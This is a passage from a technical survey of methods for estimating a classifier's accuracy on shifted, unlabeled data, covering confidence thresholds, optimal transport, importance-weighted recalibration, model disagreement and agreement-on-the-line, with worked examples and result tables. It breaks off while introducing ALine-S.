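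ATC acts as a crude error detector that flags every prediction below a confidence threshold. It sets the threshold so that false alarms and missed errors are equal in number on the source data. If they are also equal on the target data, the accuracy estimate is exact, even if the confidence scores are not calibrated. For example, if the threshold is 0.65 and six of ten target predictions are above it, ATC estimates 60% accuracy. If one of those six is wrong and one of the other four is right, the true accuracy is also 60%. If three of the six are wrong and one of the four is right, it is 40%.

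This condition is weaker than calibration in one sense, since it is a single condition on two counts rather than one on every level of confidence. But AC also needs only one equality, between average confidence and accuracy. Neither condition implies the other, and neither can be checked without target labels. The case for ATC is therefore mostly empirical. In tests by Garg and colleagues, it usually had a much smaller error than AC and DoC.

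### A toy model in which the threshold transfers

Garg and colleagues also give one setting in which ATC provably works. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and two features:

- The invariant feature always reveals the class. It is uniformly distributed between γ and c for class 1, and between −c and −γ for class −1, with 0 < γ < c.
- The spurious feature is 1 or −1. It matches the class for a share p of source inputs, where p is between 0.5 and 1, and for any share p′ of target inputs.

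A linear classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the two features, and its confidence grows with the sum's distance from zero. A classifier that gave the spurious feature no weight could be right every time, but earlier theory shows that training typically gives that feature some weight. Accuracy then depends on how often the feature is misleading.

For example, let γ = 1 and c = 5, and suppose the classifier adds the invariant feature to twice the spurious one. When the spurious feature matches the class, the sum is at least 3 away from zero and the prediction is right. When it doesn't match, the prediction is wrong if the invariant feature has a size between 1 and 2, which happens for a quarter of these inputs. If the spurious feature doesn't match the class for 10% of source inputs, the source error is 2.5%.

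ATC must now find a threshold with 2.5% of source inputs below it. The inputs with model outputs nearest to zero are all misleading ones whose invariant feature is close to 2 in size. Exactly a quarter of the misleading inputs have an invariant feature between 1.5 and 2.5 in size, and these make up the required 2.5%. ATC counts all of them as errors, although the model is right on those from 2 to 2.5. It also misses the model's errors on those from 1 to 1.5. The two groups are equally large, so the mistakes cancel out.

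ATC's estimate stays correct however common misleading inputs become, because a quarter of them are always wrong and a quarter are always in the band. If 60% of target inputs are misleading, the true accuracy is 85%, and ATC estimates 85%. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change any prediction or ATC's estimate, but it would push almost every confidence close to 1. AC would then estimate 97.9% and DoC 95.8%.

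The theorem of Garg and colleagues covers any classifier of this form that gives the invariant feature a positive weight. If the spurious feature also has a positive weight, then with probability 1 − δ the estimate from n source examples is off by at most

√( log(8/δ) / (n(1 − p)) ).

The denominator is the expected number of misleading source examples, because only those examples help place the threshold. With 10,000 source examples, 10% of them misleading, and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7 percentage points.

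The proof assumes that the shift changes how many inputs are misleading but not how those inputs are distributed. Garg and colleagues show that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the invariant feature's range shrinks in the target. If its size in the example lies between 1 and 2.2 instead of between 1 and 5, the classifier is wrong between 1 and 2, which is now 83% of the misleading inputs. The band from 1.5 to 2.5 is cut off at 2.2 and contains only 58% of them. With 60% misleading inputs, the true accuracy is 50%, but ATC estimates 65%. The shift has removed some of the correct predictions below the threshold, so they no longer fully offset the wrong ones above it. Shrinking the range only to between 1 and 3 would leave the estimate exact, because the whole band would still fit inside it.

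In real images, a shift that makes backgrounds misleading more often probably also changes how the objects look. The toy model is therefore more useful for explaining how ATC can succeed without calibration than for predicting that it will.

### Confidence optimal transport

AC, DoC and ATC all ignore which classes the model predicts. Suppose the classes in the example are cat, dog and horse, and the ten source labels are four cats, three dogs and three horses. On the target, the model predicts "dog" for the inputs with confidence 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62, and "cat" for the other seven. If the target has the same class proportions as the source, only four of its inputs are cats, so at least three of the seven "cat" predictions are wrong. The error is then at least 30%, so AC's estimate of 27.5% is too low.

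Lu and colleagues call this mismatch between predicted and true class frequencies pseudo-label shift. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they found that AC was further off the larger the mismatch was. Their estimator, confidence optimal transport (COT), corrects for it by assuming that class frequencies have not changed. It assigns a label y_i to each target input x_i so that the labels occur as often as in the source, and it picks the assignment with the lowest average cost:

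estimated error = minimum average of 1 − f_{y_i}(x_i).

Lu and colleagues define the cost as the largest gap, across classes, between the model's probability and the assigned label's value, which is 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. This equals one minus the probability of the assigned class. Without the constraint on frequencies, every input would get its predicted class, and the estimate would equal AC. The constraint can only raise the cost, so COT's accuracy estimate is never higher than AC's.

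In the example, three "cat" predictions have to change to "horse". The changes that move the least probability are for the inputs with confidence 0.58, 0.52 and 0.45. If the model gives "horse" probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35 for these, the total moved is 0.28 + 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.60 over ten inputs, or 6 points. COT therefore estimates 66.5%. Lu and colleagues prove that if class frequencies stay the same, COT's estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift, however badly calibrated the model is. AC has no such guarantee. If a model became certain that every input was a cat, AC would estimate its accuracy at 100%.

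A variant called COTT uses a threshold, like ATC, instead of the average cost, so that a few extreme costs don't dominate the estimate. It fits the threshold on source data so that the share of costs above it equals the source error. Finding the best assignment takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, so Lu and colleagues split large test sets into batches of 10,000, which take about ten seconds each.

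COT had a lower estimation error than AC on every dataset tested. Its average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 9.1 for AC, and 2.1 points on corrupted CIFAR-100, compared with 10.8. But COT and COTT cannot distinguish a model that predicts too many cats from a target that contains more cats. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled as toxic or not, class frequencies differ between source and target. COTT overestimated the model's error on this dataset by 4.7 points, while AC's estimate was off by 1.5. Both COT and COTT are therefore a poor choice when a model detects a disease whose prevalence may have changed. The label-shift methods of Lipton and colleagues would apply in that case.

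### Corrections for each class

Temperature scaling, DoC and ATC apply one correction to all classes. Li and colleagues argue that this goes wrong when some classes are rare in training, because networks tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. Suppose 90% of source predictions are for a common class, with average confidence 92% and accuracy 90%. The other 10% are for a rare class, with average confidence 62% and accuracy 80%. Overall confidence and accuracy are both 89%, so the model looks calibrated. If the model predicts each class half the time on the target, and the confidence and accuracy for each class stay the same, overall accuracy is 85% but the AC estimate is 77%.

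MOVAL, the tool Li and colleagues developed, fits separate parameters for each class so that confidence matches performance within that class. This also allows MOVAL to estimate sensitivity, but a very rare class has few source examples for fitting its parameters. MOVAL also combines several confidence scores. In tests on six tasks, Li and colleagues report that it reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation (labeling every pixel of an image), compared with the best existing methods.

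Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, make a similar objection to ATC's single threshold. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with two classes, they found that one class needed a much higher confidence than the other before its predictions were reliably right. Their method uses logits instead of softmax outputs, because softmax discards any amount added equally to all logits. It learns from source data which regions of logit space contain mostly right predictions. On Waterbirds, the accuracy estimates from its two versions were off by 0.3 and 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 for ATC and 0.8 for AC. But on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, they were off by about 7 points, compared with 3.9 for ATC and 2.4 for COT. Using the model's outputs in more detail did not help there, perhaps because the finer pattern the method learned was specific to the source data.

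### Recalibrating for the target with importance weights

Under covariate shift, the calibration itself can be repaired. Białek and colleagues do this with Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which they published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. PAPE is designed for binary classifiers on tabular data, such as patient or census records, and has five steps:

1. Collect n_s labeled source examples and n_t unlabeled target inputs.
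2. Train a second classifier, h, to tell target inputs from source inputs, as in importance weighting.
3. Give each source example the weight w(x) = (n_s/n_t) · h(x)/(1 − h(x)).
4. Using these weights, fit a function c that maps the original model's scores to the observed labels.
5. Apply c to the model's scores on the target inputs and average the resulting probabilities of being right.

Among patients with a score of 0.9, the young have a weight of 0.25 and the old a weight of 4. The weighted share of ill patients is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.70 = 0.75, so c maps a score of 0.9 to 0.75, the correct value for the target. PAPE uses the new probabilities only to estimate accuracy, so the model's predictions do not change. Białek and colleagues prove that the error in the accuracy estimate is at most the average calibration error that remains on the target.

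Importance weighting could estimate accuracy directly from the same weights. PAPE has the advantage of averaging probabilities over target inputs, whereas importance weighting averages weighted ones and zeros over source examples. Białek and colleagues show that, without a shift, PAPE's estimate varies no more than importance weighting's. But their comparison assumes that c is already perfect. In practice c is fitted to the same noisy labels and weights, so some of that noise enters PAPE's estimate through step 4.

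The main test used American census records from 2015 to 2018, with five prediction tasks, such as whether a person is employed, in each of the 50 states. Białek and colleagues trained five kinds of model on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. After exclusions, they had 959 combinations of model and dataset, with 36,557 batches. They divided the error of each estimate by the standard deviation of the performance measure across random samples of 2,000 records from 2016. If performance had varied only by chance, using the 2016 performance as the estimate would have given an average error of about 0.8 on this scale.

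| Estimator | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 performance, unchanged | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| COT | 2.10 | – | – |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC, with a fitted regression | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| PAPE without weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. Garg and colleagues designed ATC to estimate accuracy alone, so its poor results in the other two columns are weak evidence against it. But even its accuracy estimates were barely better than assuming that accuracy had not changed.

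PAPE had the lowest error in every column, but the differences in accuracy are small in absolute terms. For a model that is 80% accurate, one standard deviation is about 0.9 points, so PAPE would be off by 0.87 points on average, PAPE without weights by 0.97, and the unadjusted 2016 accuracy by 1.45. The weights helped more when performance had changed a lot. PAPE's root-mean-square error for accuracy, which emphasizes large errors, was 1.28, compared with 1.75 without weights.

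Białek and colleagues also tested eight datasets from TableShift, a collection whose shifts need not be covariate shifts. PAPE again had the lowest error for accuracy, at 1.52, compared with 1.59 for importance weighting and 2.11 for the unadjusted accuracy. But they fitted the estimators on labeled data from both the source and the shifted domain, so this test was easier than estimating accuracy from source labels alone.

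Three of the four authors worked at NannyML, a company that develops model-monitoring methods and promotes PAPE in its article *Estimating Model Performance Without Labels*. They chose the datasets and implemented the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Białek and colleagues write that PAPE needs no assumptions about the nature of the covariate shift. The user need not say which features have changed, but the shift must still be a covariate shift. If the same kind of patient becomes more likely to be ill, c reproduces the old relationship and the estimate is wrong. Like importance weighting, PAPE also needs overlap between source and target. Estimating the weights takes more data as the number of features grows, so the method works best with few features. Photographs, for which researchers developed most of the other estimators here, are about the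 hardest case for it.

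## Disagreement between models as an estimate of error

When two classifiers predict different classes for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of target inputs, their error rates must therefore average at least 10%. The average could be far higher, because both models could be wrong wherever they agree. Estimating accuracy from disagreement requires an assumption about how the models' errors are related, and the estimate depends on that assumption. If the models are equally accurate on a two-class task and err independently, 20% disagreement implies that each is 89% accurate. If they are typical members of a calibrated ensemble, each is 80% accurate. If one model is always right, the other is 80% accurate.

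### Independent errors

Suppose two binary classifiers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which is the same as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

One agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies, but three models give three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that contain p₁ and dividing by the third gives

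(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

For example, suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, models 1 and 3 on 68%, and models 2 and 3 on 63.5%. The right side is 0.48 × 0.36 / 0.27 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 = 0.8 and model 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 72.5% for model 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 27.5% would produce the same agreement rates, so one must also assume that most of the models do better than guessing.

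This calculation uses no labels, not even from the source. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare several tests for a disease without a definitive test to check them against. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, applied agreement rates to learned classifiers, and on two real datasets their estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy.

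Real models often fail on the same inputs, however. Suppose all three models are wrong on an unusual 10% of inputs, and behave as before on the other 90%. The agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 71.2% and 67.2%, and the formula gives:

| Model | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 91% |
| 2 | 72% | 83% |
| 3 | 65% | 76% |

The shared errors lower every model's accuracy by 7 to 9 points but raise its estimated accuracy, because the formula counts agreement on a wrong answer as evidence of accuracy. The same bias appears if inputs merely differ in difficulty, since the models then make most of their errors on the same hard inputs. It also affects language models that make the same mistakes.

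More models do not necessarily solve this. Four models have six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies, so the equations may be inconsistent, which would reveal dependent errors. But if all the models are equally accurate and every pair shares errors to the same extent, the six rates are equal and fit the formula perfectly despite the dependence. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes the general point that the correlation between two models' errors is a separate unknown, which their error rates do not determine.

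Platanios and colleagues therefore also treated the problem as an optimization over the agreement rates, with weaker assumptions than full independence. Later, Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) instead used a Bayesian model of the classifiers' outputs, and Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints between classes. For instance, if one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one must be wrong. Such a constraint can expose an error even when all the classifiers for a class agree.

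### Independence within each class

Models' errors can be dependent simply because one class is harder than the other. The model for clear and shadowed scans was right on 90% of healthy patients and 60% of ill ones. Suppose three such models err independently within each class, and the classes are equally common. Each pair agrees on 82% of healthy patients and 52% of ill ones, or 67% overall. The three-model formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 79%, while the true accuracy is 75%. The estimate is too high because the models make most of their errors on ill patients.

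*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) estimates each model's accuracy on each class separately. Three binary models then have six unknown accuracies, and the share of one class in the target data is the seventh unknown. The models can produce eight patterns of predictions, whose frequencies sum to one, so these frequencies give seven independent numbers. Using only agreement rates would discard some of this information.

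The method codes the two classes as 1 and −1. If b is the difference between their frequencies and πᵢ is model i's average accuracy over the two classes, the covariance of two models' predictions is

(1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1).

For the scans, b is 0 and the covariance is 0.25, which gives the correct value of 75%. If b is unknown, it can be estimated from the covariance of three models' predictions. The method then estimates each model's accuracy on each of the two classes from how often the model predicts each class. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the errors in these estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of target inputs. For more than two classes, they repeatedly compare one class with all the others. This recovers how often a model is right on each class, which is enough to compute its accuracy, but not which wrong class it predicts. However, merging classes of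 unequal difficulty can make the models' errors dependent again.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) applies the same idea to a single model. The method divides each input into three parts, or views, that are independent once the true class is known. For example, a pneumonia classifier might add up scores from an X-ray, a blood test and a list of symptoms. If the three scores usually favor the same class, they are probably right. The method also works for the log loss, which penalizes a model for giving the true class a low probability, and it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed within a class.

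The target data may be very different from the source data, because the method's assumption is only about the target. But the method can't detect whether the classes have swapped meanings, because the unlabeled data would look the same if only the labels "ill" and "healthy" changed places. Steinhardt and Liang therefore report the lowest loss over all possible matchings of the classes, which is correct only if the model's scores still favor the right classes on average. Each view must also carry some information about the class, and two views are not enough for an exact answer.

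The views may also be dependent within a class. Among patients with pneumonia, for example, severe cases probably show up clearly in all three views and mild cases in none. Steinhardt and Liang show that independence within finer groups, such as mild and severe cases, is sufficient if the model's outputs, or additional functions of the views, can distinguish these groups.

### Disagreement within a calibrated ensemble

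Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds often disagree at a rate close to their error rate, even though they should share many errors and the formula for independent errors therefore doesn't apply. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported this match in 2020 for models trained on separate datasets. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that it nearly holds even when both networks train on the same data. They call it the generalization disagreement equality (GDE), meaning that, averaged over training runs, the rate at which two runs disagree equals the error rate of one run.

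Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality holds if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated on the target. Here the ensemble's probability for a class is the share of runs that predict it. In a two-class task, take all inputs for which 70% of runs predict class 0 and 30% predict class 1:

1. Two independent runs disagree if one predicts 0 and the other 1. This happens with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.
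2. Because the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of these inputs belong to class 0 and 30% to class 1.
3. On inputs from class 0, a random run is wrong with probability 0.3. On inputs from class 1, it is wrong with probability 0.7.
4. Its error rate is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%.

For a split of q to 1 − q, both rates are 2q(1 − q). Because the rates are equal at every split, they are equal over the whole dataset, though not necessarily on individual inputs. The 42% is the error of a typical single run, whereas a majority vote of the runs would be wrong on 30% of these inputs.

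The proof relies on the true labels being distributed like the predictions of one more training run, so on average two runs disagree as often as one run is wrong. The theorem allows more than two classes and requires calibration only on average over the classes. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between average disagreement and average error is at most the calibration error over all classes.

Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks in each of several ways, with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images per network. When the networks differed in both training images and initial weights, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. When they differed only in initial weights, the error was 33.7% and the disagreement was 30.7%, so using disagreement to estimate error would have overestimated accuracy by 3 points. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

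They also tested shifts between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks first trained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately except from photographs to cartoons and between photographs and sketches in either direction. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, later found that GDE's accuracy estimates were off by only 3 points on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions, but by 28 points on shifts between sets of digits and 38 points on Office-Home, which contains everyday objects in photographs, art, clip art and product pictures.

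### Why the calibration premise is hard to use

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives a shorter proof, which shows that the equality nearly restates its premise. The expected disagreement rate on an input is one minus the sum of the squared vote shares, so a 70/30 split gives 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 42%. This rate is the error that the ensemble's own probabilities imply, much as average confidence is the accuracy that a single model's probabilities imply. Estimating error by training a second network and measuring disagreement therefore still depends on calibration.

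A shift can break this calibration without changing the votes. Suppose the ensemble still splits 70/30 on some target inputs, but the majority is right on only 40% of them. A randomly chosen run's error is now 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54%, while disagreement is still 42%. If every run has learned the same misleading feature and predicts the same wrong class, disagreement is zero and the error is 100%.

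Kirsch and Gal tested the premise with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured calibration on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration worsened on both datasets as they included inputs with more disagreement between the networks, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern on ImageNet and on the photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The theorem is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a user most needs a warning.

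They also object that the argument is circular, because anyone with the labels needed to verify calibration could measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this in the final version of their paper, but suggest that it may be possible to assume calibration when there is no shift.

Disagreement may still predict error better than the theorem implies. Kirsch and Gal found that the actual gap between error and disagreement leveled off as disagreement rose, even though calibration kept getting worse. Error became an almost linear function of disagreement, with an offset. This suggests fitting a line, as methods based on agreement-on-the-line do, rather than assuming that the two rates are equal.

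### A reference model in place of labels

If a second model were always right, its disagreement rate with the tested model would equal the tested model's error rate. A second model that is sometimes wrong can still help, because the disagreement rate differs from the tested model's error rate by at most the second model's error rate. Within that bound, the estimate's accuracy depends on which mistakes the second model makes.

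Suppose the tested model is wrong on 30 of 100 inputs and the reference model is wrong on 10. If the reference makes its 10 mistakes on inputs that the tested model classifies correctly, the models disagree on 40 inputs, and the estimated accuracy is 60% instead of the true 70%. If all 10 of its mistakes repeat the tested model's, they disagree on 20 inputs, and the estimate is 80%. With five mistakes of each kind, they disagree on 30 inputs, and the estimate is the correct 70%. A reference that repeated every mistake of the tested model and made no others would give an estimate of 100%.

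Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, look for a reference that is accurate on the target by making source and target inputs look alike inside the network:

1. Train a network to classify labeled source inputs while making its internal features for source and target inputs hard to tell apart.
2. Continue training it to disagree with the tested model on target inputs as much as possible, with a penalty if its source error rises or the two sets of features move apart.
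3. Use the final disagreement rate as the estimated error.

Many networks can do well in step 1, and some of them would repeat the tested model's mistakes. Step 2 therefore searches these networks for the one that disagrees most with the tested model. Other methods use a similar search to find the critics with which they compute an upper bound on error.

On shifts between digit datasets, Chuang and colleagues' estimates were off by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 40.6 for a confidence-based method. On Office-31, a set of office objects photographed in different settings, the errors were 3.4 and 10.6 points, respectively.

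Similar features do not guarantee correct classes, though. A very flexible network can place target cats where source dogs are and target dogs where source cats are, which matches the two sets of features perfectly but gets every target prediction wrong. Chuang and colleagues found that target error first fell and then rose as they added layers to the part of the network that produces the features. Choosing the best number of layers requires an estimate of target error, which is the original problem, so they use a further set of reference models.

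Matching features can also cause errors under label shift. Suppose half the source images are cats and half are dogs, but 80% of the target images are cats. If the network classifies the source perfectly and matches the source and target feature distributions exactly, it must classify half the target images as dogs. Only 20% are dogs, so at least 30% of its predictions on the target images are wrong.

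### Self-training ensembles

Chen and colleagues observe that the reference need not know the right answer where the tested model is wrong. It only has to give a different one. Their method therefore uses an ensemble, whose members may guess differently on inputs that none of them understands, and trains it further to disagree with the tested model:

1. Train several models on the source data, typically five.
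2. Flag each target input on which their majority vote differs from the tested model's prediction.
3. Use the majority vote as a provisional label for each flagged input.
4. Train the ensemble further on the source data and, with a small weight, on the flagged inputs.
5. Repeat from step 2, usually for five rounds in total, and report the share of unflagged inputs as the estimated accuracy.

Even if the provisional labels are wrong, training on them makes the ensemble disagree with the tested model on the flagged inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that the final estimate is accurate under three conditions. The ensemble must be right on nearly all inputs that the tested model gets right, it must keep disagreeing with the tested model on flagged inputs, and its members must either be right or disagree with one another on the tested model's errors that are not yet flagged. The third condition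 fails if the whole ensemble repeats the tested model's mistake.

They built the ensemble in two ways, from different random initial weights or with the feature matching of Chuang and colleagues. The table gives the average errors of the accuracy estimates, in points, for ordinary networks without feature matching as the tested models:

| Target data | Average confidence | Chuang and colleagues | Ensemble, random weights | Ensemble, matched features |
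|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office-31 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| iWildCam | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Feature matching helped everywhere except on iWildCam, where the species occur at different rates in the source and target. The ensemble with random weights was the most accurate there but off by about 15 points on digits and corrupted photographs. Choosing between the two therefore takes some knowledge of the shift, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

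### Adapting the tested model without source data

A hospital may receive a trained model without the patient records used to train it. Lee and colleagues' method needs only the model and unlabeled target inputs. It copies the model, freezes the copy's final classification layer, and trains the remaining layers to make confident, consistent predictions on the target inputs. The adapted copy then serves as the reference against which the original model's predictions are compared.

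Because the reference model starts as a copy of the tested model, it is likely to keep some of the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues compensate by slightly altering each input to the copy in the direction that changes its prediction most, while the tested model gets the original input. The copy's predictions near a boundary between classes may flip, which raises the disagreement rate. The size of the alteration depends on the copy's uncertainty, how far its prediction has moved from the tested model's, the number of classes, and the contrast of the images.

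Lee and colleagues tested their method on 63 shifts in six groups of datasets. Its error, averaged over the six groups, was 3.0 points, compared with 4.4 for the ensemble with matched features, 11.5 for the method of Chuang and colleagues, and 19.0 for GDE. If each of the 63 shifts counts equally, their method ties with the ensemble with matched features at 3.3 points, despite using no source data.

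The alterations add disagreement without identifying which predictions are wrong, so the estimate is right only if they add the right amount. On Office-31, alterations of a fixed size gave an average error of 4.7 points, while the full adjustment gave 2.5. Lee and colleagues included the adjustment for the number of classes because it improved their results, so it may work less well on unfamiliar shifts. The alteration would also probably not change a mistake that the copy makes with great confidence, far from any boundary.

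### Using a foundation model as the reference

A reference trained on different data may have fewer mistakes in common with the tested model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP or SigLIP, two models trained on large collections of images with accompanying text. These can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, without any training on the task. The method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), combines their predictions with the tested model's:

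1. Apply temperature scaling to the foundation model's similarity scores, choosing the temperature that brings its probabilities on the target closest to the tested model's.
2. Average the two models' probabilities for each input, weighting each model by its confidence.
3. Multiply the tested model's probability for each class by the combined probability and add up the products. This score measures how well the tested model agrees with the combination.
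4. Turn the scores into an estimated error with a threshold fitted on source data, as in ATC.

Without the first step, the combination would give CLIP too little weight, because its raw scores produce almost equal probabilities for all classes.

Suppose the tested model gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while CLIP gives them 0.4 and 0.6 after step 1. The confidences are 0.9 and 0.6, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The combined probability of "cat" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and the score is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66. With a threshold of 0.70, FRAP would count the prediction as wrong. But if the tested model had given "cat" 0.99, the score would be 0.76, and FRAP would count the prediction as right. The tested model is part of its own reference, so FRAP can count a confident mistake as right even when the foundation model disagrees.

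Across 18 target sets, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP. The average was 6.7 for COTT, the thresholded version of confidence optimal transport, and 14.9 for GDE. With CLIP, FRAP was the most accurate method on six sets. Its small overall lead over COTT comes from the four sets based on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the other 14, FRAP with CLIP averaged 6.9 points and COTT 5.2. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and DoC by 2.0. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute FRAP's uneven results to the limits of the foundation model.

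They also tested how much the reference contributes:

| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| CLIP's predictions used as the true labels | 10.3 |
| SigLIP's predictions used as the true labels | 9.2 |
| FRAP with random probabilities as the reference | 8.1 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.3 |
| FRAP with SigLIP at a fixed temperature | 5.7 |

Combining the models worked better than trusting the foundation model alone. But FRAP lost only 1.6 points when random probabilities replaced CLIP's, and then performed about as well as ATC, which averaged 8.5 points. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the tested model's own confidence and the threshold fitted on source data. Choosing the temperature on the target data made little difference with CLIP and made the estimates worse with SigLIP. Li, Zhao and colleagues still recommend this step for reference models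 whose built-in temperature is unreliable, but do not settle how to choose the best reference model for a given task.

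## Predicting accuracy from the linear trend in agreement

An agreement rate can help estimate accuracy even when the two are not equal. If the gap between them follows a regular pattern, one can measure it on the source data, where labels exist, and correct for it on the target. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found such a pattern in neural networks, and it closely resembles an earlier finding about accuracy.

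### Accuracy-on-the-line

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues plotted the target accuracies of many models against their source accuracies. For many common shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a rising straight line, even though the models had very different designs. This pattern, called accuracy-on-the-line, means the best model on the source is usually the best on the target too. Anyone who knew the line's slope and intercept could convert a source accuracy into a target accuracy, but fitting the line requires target labels, which aren't available here.

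The line is straightest after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹. This is the inverse of Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%. A rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, is about 11 times as large on the transformed scale as a rise from 50% to 51%.

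Miller and colleagues proved that the line is exact in a simple case, which *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* restates. Two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability

Φ( θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ) ).

If the shift multiplies the means by α and the covariance by γ², it multiplies the ratio inside the brackets by α/γ, whatever the weights are. On the probit scale, all linear classifiers therefore lie on a line through zero with slope α/γ. For example, if the means stay the same and γ = 1.25, the slope is 0.8, and source accuracies of 95% and 80% become 90.6% and 75.0%. A shift that changes the shape of the covariance does more harm to classifiers that rely on the features that became noisier, so those classifiers no longer lie on the line.

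### A matching line for agreement

Baek and colleagues plotted agreement rates in the same way, with one point for each pair of models, using hundreds of networks and more than 20 shifts. Agreement rates lay on a line when accuracies did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and were scattered when accuracies were. The table gives their results for eight shifts on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in target values that the line explains.

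| Target data | Accuracy: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766, −0.266 | 0.974 |
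| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |

CIFAR-10.2, another repeat of the CIFAR-10 collection process, was the only one of the first six shifts for which the two slopes differed by more than chance would explain. On Camelyon17 the slopes nearly match, but the lines explain only about a quarter of the variation, so they are of little use for judging any one model.

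Agreement does not have to follow the accuracy line, even in the simple case where that line is exact. For example, two linear classifiers that rely on independent features and are each 95% accurate on the source agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of source inputs. If the accuracy line has a slope of 0.8, each is 90.6% accurate on the target, so they agree on 83.0% of target inputs. Applying the accuracy line to their source agreement would instead predict 85.3%.

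### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues built two estimators on the matching lines. The simpler one, ALine-S, has three steps:

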